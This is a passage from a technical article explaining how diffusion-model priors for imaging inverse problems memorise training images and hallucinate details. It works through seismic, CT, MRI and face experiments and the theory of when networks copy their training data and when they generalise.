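The second image gets almost all the weight because of its first pixel, so it also largely determines the estimate of the second pixel, which was not measured. That estimate is 0.89 ± 0.07, but the true value is 0.1, so the error is more than ten times the reported spread.

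A better instrument makes this worse. The next table keeps the reading at 0.3 and changes only the noise level.

| Noise level | Weight of (0.2, 0.9) | Reported second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.68 ± 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.89 ± 0.07 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 0.90 ± 0.0002 |

In the one-pixel example of the previous section, less noise moved the estimate towards the truth. Here it only concentrates the estimate on one of the three stored images, all of which are wrong. Averaging the stored images can't give the true image either, because any weighted average with a first pixel of 0.3 has a second pixel of at least 0.28.

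Comparing the result with the data catches this failure only if the noise is very low. At a noise level of 0.1, the image with the most weight misses the reading by one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. At 0.01, it would miss by ten, which is a clear sign of a problem. The weights don't reveal the problem because they always add up to 1. Even when all three images fit the data very badly, the best of them still gets nearly all the weight.

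### How many images would be enough

A lookup can, in principle, estimate the posterior correctly. Statisticians do the same calculation in importance sampling, where they draw examples from a prior, weight each by its likelihood and average the results. If the training images are random draws from the right population, the lookup approaches the correct posterior as their number grows. Whether it works in practice depends on how many images it needs.

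Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how much the data change the prior. For a single Gaussian component with a prior spread of s and a noise level of g, D averages ½ ln(1 + s²/g²). With s = 1 and g = 0.1, that is about 2.3, so roughly ten stored values are enough. But the divergences of independent components add, so the required numbers multiply. Ten such components need about ten billion stored images, and a hundred need about 10¹⁰⁰. Lowering the noise to 0.01 raises the requirement from ten to a hundred per component, so a more precise instrument can make a lookup among stored images less adequate.

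Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of divergence. They also describe how the largest weight approaches 1 when there are too few examples. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, 1/(w₁² + w₂² + ...), which equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. For the three stored images above, it is 2.1 at a noise level of 0.3 and 1.04 at 0.1.

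The number of pixels overstates the difficulty, though. Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that the effective dimension of a problem is often much lower than its nominal one, because some parameters matter little, others are well known in advance, and there may be few data. In the Gaussian formula, a null-space component has a divergence of zero and adds nothing to the requirement. Hosseini and Huang's *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) shows more generally that, under some assumptions, the error in the posterior shrinks at the same rate as the error in the learned prior, so gathering more training images does eventually work. But for an informative measurement of a complicated object, a pure lookup would need far more images than anyone could collect, so a useful model has to produce images that it has not stored.

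### When the stored images are slightly blurred

In diffusion models, the lookup becomes a weighted average. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact optimum of denoising training. Given a noisy picture, the optimal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images. Each image's weight falls off as exp(−d²/2h²), where d is its distance from the noisy picture and h is the noise level (omitting a scaling factor that some versions use). At high noise levels, many training images contribute to the average. As the noise falls, the nearest one dominates. The paper also proves that a deterministic form of the generating process can end only at a training image or on a boundary equally far from two of them. Its experiments strongly suggest that the process practically always ends at a training image.

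In practice, developers stop the process at a small noise level above zero. The memorised prior is then a mixture of narrow Gaussians of width h, one centred on each of the N training images.

For a pixel that the instrument reads directly, each narrow Gaussian works like the prior in the one-pixel example, with the stored value as its average and h as its spread. The measurement moves its centre by a fraction h²/(h² + g²) of the distance from the stored value to the reading. For a general forward model, Siahkoohi and Sabeddu use a linear approximation near each stored image, F(x) ≈ F(xₙ) + Jₙ(x − xₙ). The matrix Jₙ contains the rates at which the measurements change as the pixels change. The posterior is then another mixture of Gaussians:

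misfit rₙ = y − F(xₙ)

covariance Cₙ = (I/h² + JₙᵀJₙ/g²)⁻¹

centre μₙ = xₙ + CₙJₙᵀrₙ/g²

weight wₙ ∝ exp(−½ rₙᵀ(h²JₙJₙᵀ + g²I)⁻¹rₙ)

Each centre starts at a stored image and moves in the direction that reduces the misfit. The matrix Jₙᵀ turns the misfit into a change in the image, as Aᵀ does in the Landweber iteration. Cₙ limits how far the centre moves, and it allows less movement when h is small.

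If a pattern v is in the null space, then Jₙv = 0. The correction Jₙᵀrₙ has no component along v, because vᵀJₙᵀrₙ = (Jₙv)ᵀrₙ = 0. In that direction, the centre therefore stays at the stored image whatever the measurement. The width along v also remains h, because the covariance formula gives Cₙv = h²v.

The table applies this to the two-pixel example, again with a noise level of 0.1. Its second column gives the measured pixel of the Gaussian that began at (0.2, 0.9).

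| Width h | First pixel after the shift | Weight | Reported second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 44% | 0.55 ± 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 88% | 0.84 ± 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 98% | 0.89 ± 0.07 |

With the largest width, the output at least shows high uncertainty about the second pixel, and the spread includes the true value of 0.1. As the width shrinks, the result approaches that of the lookup.

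Widening the spikes slightly into Gaussians can also hide the memorisation. With spikes and a noise level of 0.01, the best stored image missed the reading by ten standard deviations. With Gaussians of width 0.1, the first pixel can move from 0.2 to 0.299, which fits the reading almost perfectly. The second pixel is still reported as 0.89 ± 0.12. The image now passes the comparison with the data, even though its unmeasured second pixel still comes from the stored images.

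Siahkoohi and Sabeddu checked their formulas on two small nonlinear problems with five stored points and a noise level of 0.3. As they reduced the width from 0.5 to 0.05, the posterior collapsed from a smooth curve to separate spikes, and the linear approximation became more accurate. For a directly measured value, the shift towards the reading falls from 74% of the distance at a width of 0.5 to under 3% at 0.05. The data still determine the weights of the spikes, so it is a slight overstatement to describe the collapsed posterior as ignoring the data entirely, as they do.

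### A seismic test

Siahkoohi and Sabeddu then trained actual networks for full waveform inversion, which computes a map of wave speeds underground from recorded seismic waves. They simulated a square region 2 km wide with 15 sources at the surface, 196 receivers at the bottom and noise of 5.5%. Each map had 200 by 200 points, but they described it with only 100 coefficients. They note that training on all 40,000 points would make memorisation worse.

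They generated artificial maps from a random process and trained separate diffusion models on 50, 200 and 1,000 of them, for about 50,000 steps each. They drew 256 maps from each model without a measurement, and another 256 using DPS, the standard method from the bedroom experiment, to fit the simulated recordings. They counted a map as a copy if its distance to the nearest training map was less than half its average distance to the others.

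| Share of copies | 50 training maps | 200 training maps | 1,000 training maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a measurement | 100% | 83% | under 1% |
| With the measurement | 58% | 5% | 0% |

The measurement reduced copying wherever the model copied without it. With 50 training maps, more than half of the reconstructions were still close to a stored map, but even the closest matches showed visible changes, whereas the closest matches without a measurement were nearly indistinguishable from training maps. The model trained on 50 maps also fitted the recordings worst, and the one trained on 1,000 fitted them best and came closest to the true map.

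Bayes' rule can account for the drop from 83% to 5% with 200 training maps. Without a measurement, about 17% of the model's output was not copied. If the uncopied maps fitted the recordings roughly ninety times better than the copies on average, they would make up 95% of the posterior. With so many recordings, a factor of ninety is a small difference. The copying rate without a measurement is therefore a poor guide to the rate in reconstructions, unless it is so close to 100% that the model produces almost nothing else.

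The choice of true map also affects how widely these figures apply. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu built it by averaging the three training maps that the 50-map model had memorised most strongly, which kept it close to the training data but different from any single example. For typical independent maps, an average of three would score about 0.7 on the researchers' distance ratio, well above their threshold of 0.5, so a perfect reconstruction would probably not have counted as a copy. But averaging also evens out differences, which makes the result less extreme than a typical map. Real geology could be much further from anything in the training set. The researchers say the model's guidance becomes unreliable in such cases, which would add to the effect of memorisation.

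#### Memorisation with a wide spread

Despite memorisation, the model trained on 50 maps had the widest spread of the three. The reported standard deviation among its coefficients reached 1.5, while the error stayed below 0.8, so it would have passed a check of only whether the error bars covered the truth. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu found that the spread came from samples landing on different stored maps. It measured the differences between those maps, which need not match the real uncertainty about the ground.

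The lookup formula alone doesn't readily explain such a wide spread. The 15 sources and 196 receivers give 2,940 source-receiver pairs. Suppose one stored map fits the recordings with an error of 20% and another with an error of 25%. With noise of 5.5%, the exponents in their weights differ by about 11,000, so an exact calculation would practically always return the first map. The samples should have included several maps only if those maps fitted almost equally well, or if the sampling method was inexact.

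DPS is inexact because, at each step, it compares the measurement only with the average of the many clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, tested this approximation in small problems where they could calculate the correct posterior. They used the same reweighting of stored examples as a reference. DPS gave the measurement too much or too little influence at intermediate steps, depending on a setting that users tune by hand. The errors included samples that fitted only the prior or only the measurement. They occurred even with a linear forward model and a correct posterior with only one peak.

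This may matter especially in the seismic test, because the true map was an average of stored maps. Early in the process, a blend of several stored maps could fit the recordings better than any one of them, and different samples could then end up as different maps from that blend. The 58% figure therefore reflects both the model and DPS, and an exact sampler might have produced more or fewer copies.

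#### Ten CT images

*Patch-Based Diffusion Models Beat Whole-Image Models for Mismatched Distribution Inverse Problems* (2024) trained a diffusion model on artificial pictures of ellipses, then continued the training on ten real CT images. After four hours of this extra training, the model generated groups of nearly identical images from different random noise. Its reconstructions from 60 viewing angles also became much worse if the extra training went on too long.

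At its best point, however, the model scored 40.54 dB, compared with 41.67 dB for a model trained on about 5,000 CT images and 36.75 dB for the best conventional method. Ten images were therefore enough for a useful prior when the measurement was informative and training stopped in time. The researchers chose the stopping point based on reconstruction quality, which requires true images for comparison.

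### Models trained on pairs of measurements and images

The lookup analysis concerns a prior that developers train separately and then combine with a measurement. Many methods instead train a network directly on pairs of measurements and images. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu expect similar risks for diffusion models of this kind, but they leave open how memorisation affects these models in practice and how its onset depends on the size of the training set, the forward model and the noise.

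The theoretical answer depends on how the training pairs are made. In *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) consider networks that return a single image and are trained on pairs with freshly simulated noise. Gaussian noise can produce any reading, so the best possible output is defined for every measurement. It is the average of the training images under the lookup weights above, about (0.20, 0.89) in the two-pixel example. As the noise goes to zero, this average becomes the training image whose measurement is nearest to the actual one. This result is for a network that can represent any function, whereas convolutional networks tend to combine patches from different training images.

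Baptista and colleagues consider the other case, in which the model sees a fixed set of pairs. For a measurement that belongs to only one pair, the optimal model returns the stored image from that pair. For every other measurement, the optimal output is undefined because the training loss does not depend on the model's output there. A new measurement almost never matches an old one exactly, so the output in practice depends entirely on how the network behaves between its training examples.

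Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, trained diffusion models on 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels, each paired with a measurement (a noisy or shrunken version of the face). When given a measurement from the training set, larger networks often returned the stored face. Smaller networks also did this when the measurements were more informative. Such copying is not necessarily an error, since the stored face is the true image for that measurement.

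With new measurements, though, copies of training images made up less than 0.2% of the samples in every setting except one, the largest network with faces shrunk to 2 by 2 pixels, where they made up 1.9%. When the measurement was an 8 by 8 face, the samples for a new person were new faces that matched it, but they were nearly identical to each other when they should have varied in the details that the measurement left open. Kim and Lee call this malign generalisation. As they made the networks wider, the average of the samples eventually became more accurate, but the spread kept shrinking.

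Kim and Lee's explanation for why samples vary so little starts with the training task. The network receives a measurement and a noisy version of the paired image, and has to return the clean image. For a given training measurement, the correct answer is the same whatever the noise, so the network can do well by ignoring the noisy image and relying on the measurement. In the simplified model that Kim and Lee analyse mathematically, this insensitivity carries over to new measurements. Random noise makes one sample differ from another, so a network that ignores it returns nearly the same image every time. In the limit of an infinitely wide network, the variation between samples falls to zero.

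With 50 training maps, the seismic model often produced copies and its samples varied too much, whereas the face model almost never produced copies and its samples varied too little. A search for copied training images would therefore have revealed the problem in the seismic model but missed the one in the face model. Kim and Lee's evidence comes from small images and from networks that receive the measurement as an extra image channel, and they say it remains an open question how supplying the measurement in other ways would affect the results.

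## When networks memorise and when they generalise

Without a measurement, the seismic network trained on 50 maps produced only copies of its training maps, while the one trained on 1,000 produced almost none. A diffusion model that meets its training goal exactly can only reproduce its training images, however many there are, so a network that produces new images must miss that goal in a way that lets it generalise.

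### What the training loss rewards

A training step takes a training image xₙ, adds Gaussian noise of level h and asks the network f for the clean image. The loss is the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖f(xₙ + hz) − xₙ‖²

The average is over the N training images and the noise z, which is new at every step. Training covers many values of h.

The weighted average of training images described in the previous section follows from this loss. Any of the N training images could have produced a given noisy picture y, and by Bayes' rule the probability that xₙ did is wₙ ∝ exp(−‖y − xₙ‖²/2h²). The expected error of an output f is then Σ wₙ‖f − xₙ‖². Its derivative, 2Σ wₙ(f − xₙ), is zero when

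f(y) = Σ wₙxₙ

Suppose there are two one-pixel training images with values 0 and 1, and the noisy pixel has the value 0.6. At h = 1 the best output is 0.52, close to the average of the two training values. At h = 0.1 it is 0.99995, almost exactly the value of the nearer training image.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why generation then ends at a training image. As the picture being generated gets closer to a training image, that image gets more weight, and the next step moves the picture more strongly towards it.

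In much of machine learning, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. For example, a large classifier may correctly label every training picture and most new ones. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot do both.

### Two networks with no images in common

A low rate of copying doesn't show that a network has learned what images in general look like. It could be producing distorted mixtures that still depend on which examples it saw. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks on sets of celebrity faces that shared no images. They then started both networks in each pair from the same random noise and compared their outputs.

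With 1 to 100 faces per training set, each network returned faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled particular training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the closest images in either training set. These networks also removed noise from new faces as well as they did from training faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found similar behaviour with pictures of bedrooms and with another type of network.

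A hundred thousand images are very few for learning an arbitrary distribution over thousands of pixels, so the networks must be biased towards some kinds of solution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the networks denoised individual pictures. In effect, a network splits the picture into patterns and shrinks each by its own factor. The penalised inversion did the same with fixed patterns, but the network's patterns depend on the picture and are ripples that follow its contours and fill the smooth areas between them.

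For artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, such patterns are known to be close to ideal, and the networks performed almost as well as possible. For some other artificial images, the networks kept ripples that an ideal denoiser would have removed. Two networks can therefore agree because their shared design leads them to the same error. Training images from a shared source can also lead them to the same error, as with the two halves of the black-hole simulations.

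### Copying starts later with more images

Most researchers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, which may be the main reason their networks don't copy training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when in training copying begins. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels, using networks of about 4 million parameters in the main series. At intervals they generated 10,000 faces and counted a face as a copy if its nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

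They also scored quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The FID reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images n. Copying began after about 300n steps. With 1,000 images, the network therefore makes good new faces between roughly 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 32,768 images, copying would start near 10 million steps by the same rule. With fewer than about 330 images, copying starts before the faces are good.

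Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying started later with more training images, even when every network had seen each of its images equally often. They used the whole training set at every step, so the delay can't be explained just by a network with more images seeing each one less often. They attribute it to the shape of the exact solution. At low noise, that solution's output jumps from one training image to another as the noisy picture crosses the boundary between them, and neural networks learn smooth functions well before jagged ones.

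This analysis uses a simplified network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts only the second. Gradient descent then learns a set of independent patterns, each at its own speed, as in the Landweber iteration. The patterns fall into a fast group and a slow group. The fast patterns describe the population as a whole, and their speed does not depend on the number of training images, n. The slow patterns describe the particular training images.

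If the network has p hidden units, the time to learn a pattern is proportional to p/λ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue (a measure of how strongly it appears in the training data). When p is much larger than n, the number of training images, the smallest eigenvalue in the slow group is roughly proportional to p/n. Dividing p by p/n gives n, so the time to memorise the set is roughly proportional to n. If n exceeds p, the simplified network can't memorise the set however long it trains.

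Marion and Wu found the same proportionality in colour photographs from CIFAR-10, using 2,048 to 16,384 training images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. They trained with Adam, the optimiser most developers use, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues had used a simpler method on faces. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but made better images before that point. The ratio of network size to training images therefore isn't enough to predict both copying and quality.

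Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models don't memorise because training ends too soon. But this rule describes a training set as a whole, and some images are at more risk than others. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the commercial-scale generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced part of their training data. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) review the causes in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. They name duplicated images as a major trigger and report that rare classes are more likely to be memorised than common ones.

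### New images from old patches

Training time explains why a network doesn't reach the exact solution, but not what it produces instead. Kamb and Ganguli explain that output in detail for convolutional networks, based on two restrictions. Each output pixel depends only on a surrounding window of the noisy picture, and the network applies the same filters everywhere, so the pixel's value mostly doesn't depend on where in the picture the window lies.

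They derived the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. It is again a weighted average, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well the surrounding window matches windows of the same size anywhere in the training images. Different parts of the output can then come from different training images, forming a mosaic of training patches.

Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. An unrestricted model could generate only these two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted model can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel matches the majority colour of its window (with the edges wrapped around). Vertical stripes meet this condition if they are at least two pixels wide. In a picture 32 pixels wide, dividing the columns into 16 adjacent pairs and colouring each pair black or white alone gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536,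 pictures. Only the two plain ones are in the training set.

The theory also predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted their formula's window size to match a trained network, which uses large windows early in generation and windows of less than about five pixels near the end. They then compared the pictures that the formula and the network produced from the same starting noise. For one common type of convolutional network, the median r² (the share of variation that the formula accounted for) was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four image collections. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Windows of a few pixels are too small to keep the number of legs consistent across distant parts of a picture.

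The fit is weaker for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of the picture influence each other. On CIFAR-10, the median r² for one such network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. These networks often turned the mosaic into a more coherent object. But an image may consist largely of training material without matching any single training image, and a search for whole-image copies would miss this.

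### Does avoiding copies take an exponential number of images?

Papers on learned priors sometimes state that the number of images needed to avoid memorisation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This claim comes from *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) and applies to a model that has learned the exact solution.

The argument compares volumes. With noise of level h, each of the n training images becomes a cloud whose volume is proportional to hᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. If the true images vary with a standard deviation of s in every direction, the noisy population fills a volume proportional to (s² + h²)^(d/2). While the clouds are large enough to cover the population, the exact solution behaves as if it knew the whole population. Once they are too small, each generated picture is stuck in the cloud of one training image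 and ends as a copy. The change happens when n × hᵈ = (s² + h²)^(d/2), which gives

h = s/√(n^(2/d) − 1)

In 100 dimensions with 1,000 images, h is 2.6 times s, so the outcome is fixed while the picture is still mostly noise. Delaying the change until h equals s would take about 10¹⁵ images, and delaying it until h is a tenth of s would take about 10¹⁰⁰.

The seismic maps also had 100 dimensions, yet 1,000 of them were enough to bring copying below 1%. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu's result shows that the exponential requirement doesn't apply to trained networks, although they cite that requirement as a reason to expect memorisation in geoscience. Biroli and colleagues don't apply it to trained networks, and write that, in practice, a smoother approximation and a large enough training set avoid the problem. In their experiments on copying, they had to keep the training sets small, with 200 pictures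 in one case and 2,000 in the others, so that the network could represent the exact solution.

A thousand examples are not necessarily enough to prevent copying, though. All the seismic networks trained for about 50,000 steps, or 1,000 steps per map for the smallest set, 250 for the middle one and 50 for the largest. Under Bonnaire and colleagues' rule, training for longer on the largest set might also have produced copies.

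### Copies of patients' scans

Medical collections are often small, and a model that copies a scan can expose a patient's data. An early study, *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023), reported large-scale memorisation. The most extensive measurements come from Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. They trained latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of each image, and generated as many images as the training set contained.

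To find copies, they trained another network to give similar codes to an image and its flipped, rotated or contrast-adjusted versions, and different codes to different images. For each training image, they found the generated image with the most similar code and counted it as a copy if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training images had a match that close among held-out real images. The table gives the results for the type of model that radiologists rated best overall.

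| Scans | Training set | Training images copied | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of coronary arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The third column can be lower than the fourth because a model may produce the same training image many times. Across all their diffusion models, the averages were 37.2% of training images and 68.7% of generated images.

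These rates depend on the counting method. When Dar and colleagues applied it to images the model had never seen, it still classified 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays as copied. Doubling the number of generated images raised these false positives to 4.6% and 9.5%. The detected copies also varied in how exact they were. Two experts each graded 50 detected X-ray copies and rejected 6. The first judged only 6 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the second judged 13. The rest differed in small structures such as vessels. Of 25 CT copies, the experts judged 16 and 22 to be exact.

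Other detectors would give different rates. Scardace and colleagues built one that approximates a standard measure of structural similarity but tolerates small shifts. On brain MRI, it scored on average 33 percentage points higher than existing methods in macro F1, a classification score that gives each category equal weight. The difference was 46 points when the images had realistic distortions. Two published rates can therefore be compared reliably only if the researchers used the same detector, threshold and number of generated images.

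Dar and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays from one collection, with the same number of passes through each set. As the set grew, the share of training images that the models copied fell from about 54% to 33% and then 18%, although the number copied rose from roughly 2,700 to 3,500. When they kept the number of training steps equal, the model trained on 20,000 X-rays copied only 5.7% of them.

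The decline fits another finding of Marion and Wu, that copying also builds up more slowly in larger sets once it begins. If only the time when copying starts mattered, equal numbers of passes should have given roughly equal shares.

### What developers can do during training

Early stopping has the best support, but developers can't rely on the usual quality scores to decide when to stop. Marion and Wu found that the FID was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with training images or test images, even as the network shifted from making new images to copying. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the score also improved, worsened and then improved again, so a developer who keeps the version with the best FID could select one that copies. In the medical experiments, the FID often fluctuated without a clear trend while the number of copies kept rising.

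The denoising loss on held-out images is more useful. Bonnaire and colleagues found that it began to rise above the training loss some time before copies appeared, so the gap gives an early warning. However, this loss is a poor measure of image quality, so developers also need to inspect the images and count copies at intervals. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu recommend using a measure of memorisation to decide when to stop training early, but did not test this. With a very small training set there may be no good moment to stop, as in the face experiments with fewer than about 330 images.

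Developers can also change the training loss. Baptista and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the denoising correction. Without the penalty, the exact solution corrects a noisy picture y in proportion to (a − y)/h², where a is the weighted average of training images. With it, the correction becomes (a − y)/(h² + c), which no longer grows without limit as the noise goes to zero.

They tested the exact formula on 20 points in two dimensions and counted a generated point as a copy if it lay within 0.01 of a training point. With c at 0.00001, every generated point was a copy, and with c at 0.01 or more, most were not. This is weak evidence about images, because a generated point still moves towards one training point and stops short of it at a distance proportional to √c. A reconstruction that differs slightly from a training image can still take the content missing from the measurements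 from that image.

Other settings have less direct support. Marion and Wu found that higher learning rates improved the images and, after adjusting for the faster training, delayed memorisation. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters, reduces copying and that larger batches increase it. In Marion and Wu's experiments, copying began earlier in proportion to batch size, so the apparent harm may come from processing more images in the same number of steps. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) locates the risk of memorisation mainly at intermediate noise levels and suggests concentrating controls there.

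Dar and colleagues tested data augmentation by randomly flipping the training images and rotating them by up to 5 degrees. The share of training images copied fell from 32.6% to 5.6% for X-rays and from 30.8% to 6.3% for brain scans. The 5.6% for X-rays is roughly the false-alarm rate, so little measurable copying may have remained. Copying fell less for knees (48.2% to 27.1%) and for CT (40.5% to 36.0%), where some outputs were flipped or rotated copies. Augmentation also made the brain images unrealistic. Smaller networks copied less overall, but Marion and Wu's results suggest they may also make worse images.

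In Marion and Wu's experiments, collecting more distinct images delayed copying and improved quality. For a reconstruction method, the new images also need to add variety, since adding more celebrity faces to a training set of celebrity faces would leave it as narrow as before.

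## How details move from one image to another

A network can learn to produce new images instead of copies and still put false details into a reconstruction. Suppose a detail d, such as a small cyst, barely changes the measurement of an image x, so that Ax and A(x + d) are nearly equal. A method that reconstructs x + d accurately shows the cyst when given A(x + d). If the method is also stable, meaning that small changes in the measurement cause only small changes in the result, it must also show the cyst when given Ax, even though the patient has no cyst. This applies to any such method, including one that has stored no training images.

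For example, the two-component instrument from the first section leaves the first component unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01. Let x be (1, 0) and d be (0, 1). Without noise, x gives the reading (1, 0) and x + d gives (1, 0.01). The table lists the second component that each of three methods returns. The correct values are 0 for x and 1 for x + d.

| Method | x | x + d | x, with noise of 0.01 in the second reading |
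|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inversion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always returning 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain inversion reconstructs both images correctly, but noise of 0.01 is enough to make it add the whole detail to x. The penalised method is stable but misses the detail when it is present. The last method is perfectly stable and reconstructs x + d exactly, but it adds the detail to every image.

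Training rewards accuracy on the training images. If all of them contain the detail, a method that always returns 1 has zero training error. If only some contain it and the training measurements have no noise, plain inversion has zero training error. The penalised method has a higher training error in both cases, although it is the only one of the three that adds almost no false detail.

### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

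*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; final version in SIAM Review, 2025) proves general versions of these statements. "Kernel" is another word for null space. The paper measures stability by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a method R can magnify the difference between two measurements. In the example, L is 100 for plain inversion and about 1 for the penalised method.

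Their theorem on detail transfer has two conditions. The measured effect of the detail, ‖Ad‖, is at most δ, and R reconstructs x + d with an error of at most δ. Then, for any noise e no larger than δ,

‖R(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

In the proof, the measurement Ax + e differs from A(x + d) by at most 2δ, with up to δ from the noise and up to δ from the detail. R magnifies this difference at most L times, and its result for x + d is off by up to δ.

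Suppose the detail has size 1 and δ is 0.01. A method with L = 5 then returns an image within 0.11 of x + d, which is at least 0.89 from the true image x. With L = 50, the bound is 1.01, so the theorem no longer rules out a correct result.

A method can therefore avoid transferring the detail by being less stable, but this has its own cost. To recover both x and x + d to within 0.01, R has to turn a difference of 0.01 between measurements into a difference of at least 0.98 between images. In general, if two images x and x′ have measurements no more than η apart and R recovers both with an error below η, its magnification near Ax is at least

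(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η

The more accurately the method reconstructs both x and x′, the less stable it must be. Adding noise equal to A(x′ − x), which is no larger than η, to the measurement of x makes it identical to the measurement of x′, so the method returns x′.

Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and stability with three networks that each reconstructed an image from about 17% of its frequency data. All three were trained on the same images, but one had no noise in its training measurements, one had a little and one had a lot. The networks trained with more noise were more stable but less accurate.

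They also argue that these errors are not rare, but the theorems behind this claim are fairly weak. For two images like x and x′, random noise that can take any value produces the false detail with a probability above zero, but that probability may be tiny. Gaussian noise with a suitable small mean can make the probability arbitrarily close to 1. However, the mean has to push the measurement of one image towards that of the other, and the theorem does not specify how small the variance may have to be. Another theorem, under stricter conditions, covers how the variance may depend on the number of measurements.

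The accompanying examples show that ordinary noise can be enough to cause errors. Gaussian noise with an average of zero made one MRI network, DeepMRI-net, remove a feature from an image without any sign of a fault. Another network, AUTOMAP, produced severe artefacts when the noise had an average derived from the worst possible noise for a different image. A practitioner would easily recognise those artefacts as a failure. Neither example shows how often such errors occur in practice.

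### Why a good test score doesn't rule it out

Gottschling and colleagues also prove a theorem that extends the argument from one pair of images to a whole collection. Let R have an error of at most δ on every image in a finite set T, and let d be a detail with ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ/(4L). Then there are infinitely many larger collections containing T on which R hallucinates almost everywhere outside T. If at most a fraction q of the cases from such a collection come from T, the result is within 2δ of the true image plus d (or plus d multiplied by a number of absolute value 1) in at least a fraction 1 − q of the cases.

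One such collection consists of the images in T and a copy of each with d subtracted. Each copy has nearly the same measurement as its original, so R returns something close to the original, which is the copy plus d. This construction also shows the theorem's limit, because it builds the collection around the method's weakness. Real brain scans, for instance, may not form such a collection. They do so only to the extent that brains differ in details that the scanner barely records.

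The set T can include the test images as well as the training images. A network can therefore do well on both and still hallucinate on other images of the kind it is meant for, which is why Gottschling and colleagues say the theorem is not about overfitting. They also prove that there is an algorithm that can avoid these errors by using information about the larger collection to choose a suitable network for each measurement. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to train such networks.

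Researchers trained a network to reconstruct a brain image containing two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb, from a simulated scan that recorded 20% of the frequency data. They designed the figure to lie in the null space, while the thumb had a large effect on the measurement. When they gave the network the measurement of the same brain without either detail, Mickey Mouse appeared in the reconstruction and the thumb did not. In a similar test with CT from 50 angles, the word "SIAM" transferred to a clean image. Both tests used deliberately inserted details and the same underlying image, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often real anatomical details move from one patient's image to another's.

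Methods without training can fall outside the scope of the theorems if they make strong enough assumptions about the image. Some conventional methods assume that an image is sparse, meaning that a few simple patterns can describe it. For suitable forward models, two sparse images with nearly equal measurements must themselves be nearly equal, so they cannot differ by a large detail. This guarantee depends on the images being sparse. Gottschling and colleagues cite several studies in which conventional methods were also unstable or handled unfamiliar images badly, though arguably less dramatically than some networks.

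### How large a false detail can be

Whether two images can be confused depends on the noise and on which images are possible. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) use this in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* to set limits on the size of false details, assuming that the noise is smaller than a known bound ε.

A method is consistent if every image it returns would have produced a measurement within ε of the actual one. This is data consistency with a strict limit. The feasible set of a measurement contains all the realistic images that could have produced it with noise below ε. An image is realistic if it belongs to some chosen collection, such as all normal and abnormal brain scans. The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between any two images in it.

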